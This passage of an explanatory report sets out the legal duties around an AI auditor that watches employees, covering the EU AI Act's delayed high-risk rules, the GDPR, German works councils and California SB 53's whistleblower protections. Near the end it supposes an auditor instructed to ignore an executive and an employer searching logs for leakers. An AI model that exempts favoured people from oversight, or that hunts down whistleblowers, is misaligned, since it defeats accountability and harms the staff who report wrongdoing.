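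The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour among them, so an auditor that scores individual administrators would probably qualify. A company might argue that it was monitoring its computers, not its people, but that would be hard to defend if reviewers received alerts about named employees.

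These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. The start date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

From then on, an employer would have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using the auditor. It would also have to assign competent people to oversee the auditor and keep the auditor's logs for at least six months. A company that built its own auditor would also have the developer's duties, such as managing risks and documenting how the auditor works. The duty to tell administrators about the auditor would not require the employer to reveal the alert threshold or the dates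 of planted incidents.

During the AI Act's delay, European employers are still subject to the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, which restricts the reuse of personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. An employer that collected logs to catch thieves would struggle to justify searching them for critics.

Germany gives staff a stronger say. Under section 87 of its Works Constitution Act, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company with a works council would need the council's agreement before switching on the auditor, and if the two sides could not agree, a conciliation board would decide. The agreement could specify which records the auditor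 reads and who may question it, and could give the council access to the log of questions. But many workplaces have no works council, and the councils do not represent senior executives, who are among the people it is most important to audit.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers reporting by employees but not monitoring of them. It forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's frontier AI law. The provision, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to the press, so it would not protect the kind of leak that OpenAI's tool reportedly searches for.

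Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An administrator who guards model weights might qualify, but one who looks after the payroll system almost certainly would not.

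SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let these employees report internally and anonymously. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes further duties, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. The company need not send that summary to an officer or director whom the report accuses. A company could hardly claim to offer anonymity if its auditor recorded who opened the reporting form, so in practice the law requires it to keep the auditor away from that channel. A log of questions put to the auditor would also help an employee prove retaliation, by showing that a manager had tried to find out who made a report.

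An employee can report to the Attorney General instead, but that office has to be able to understand the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the office is hiring an AI expert. If an administrator reported that the auditor had instructions to ignore an executive, the office would need someone who could check those instructions and the model.
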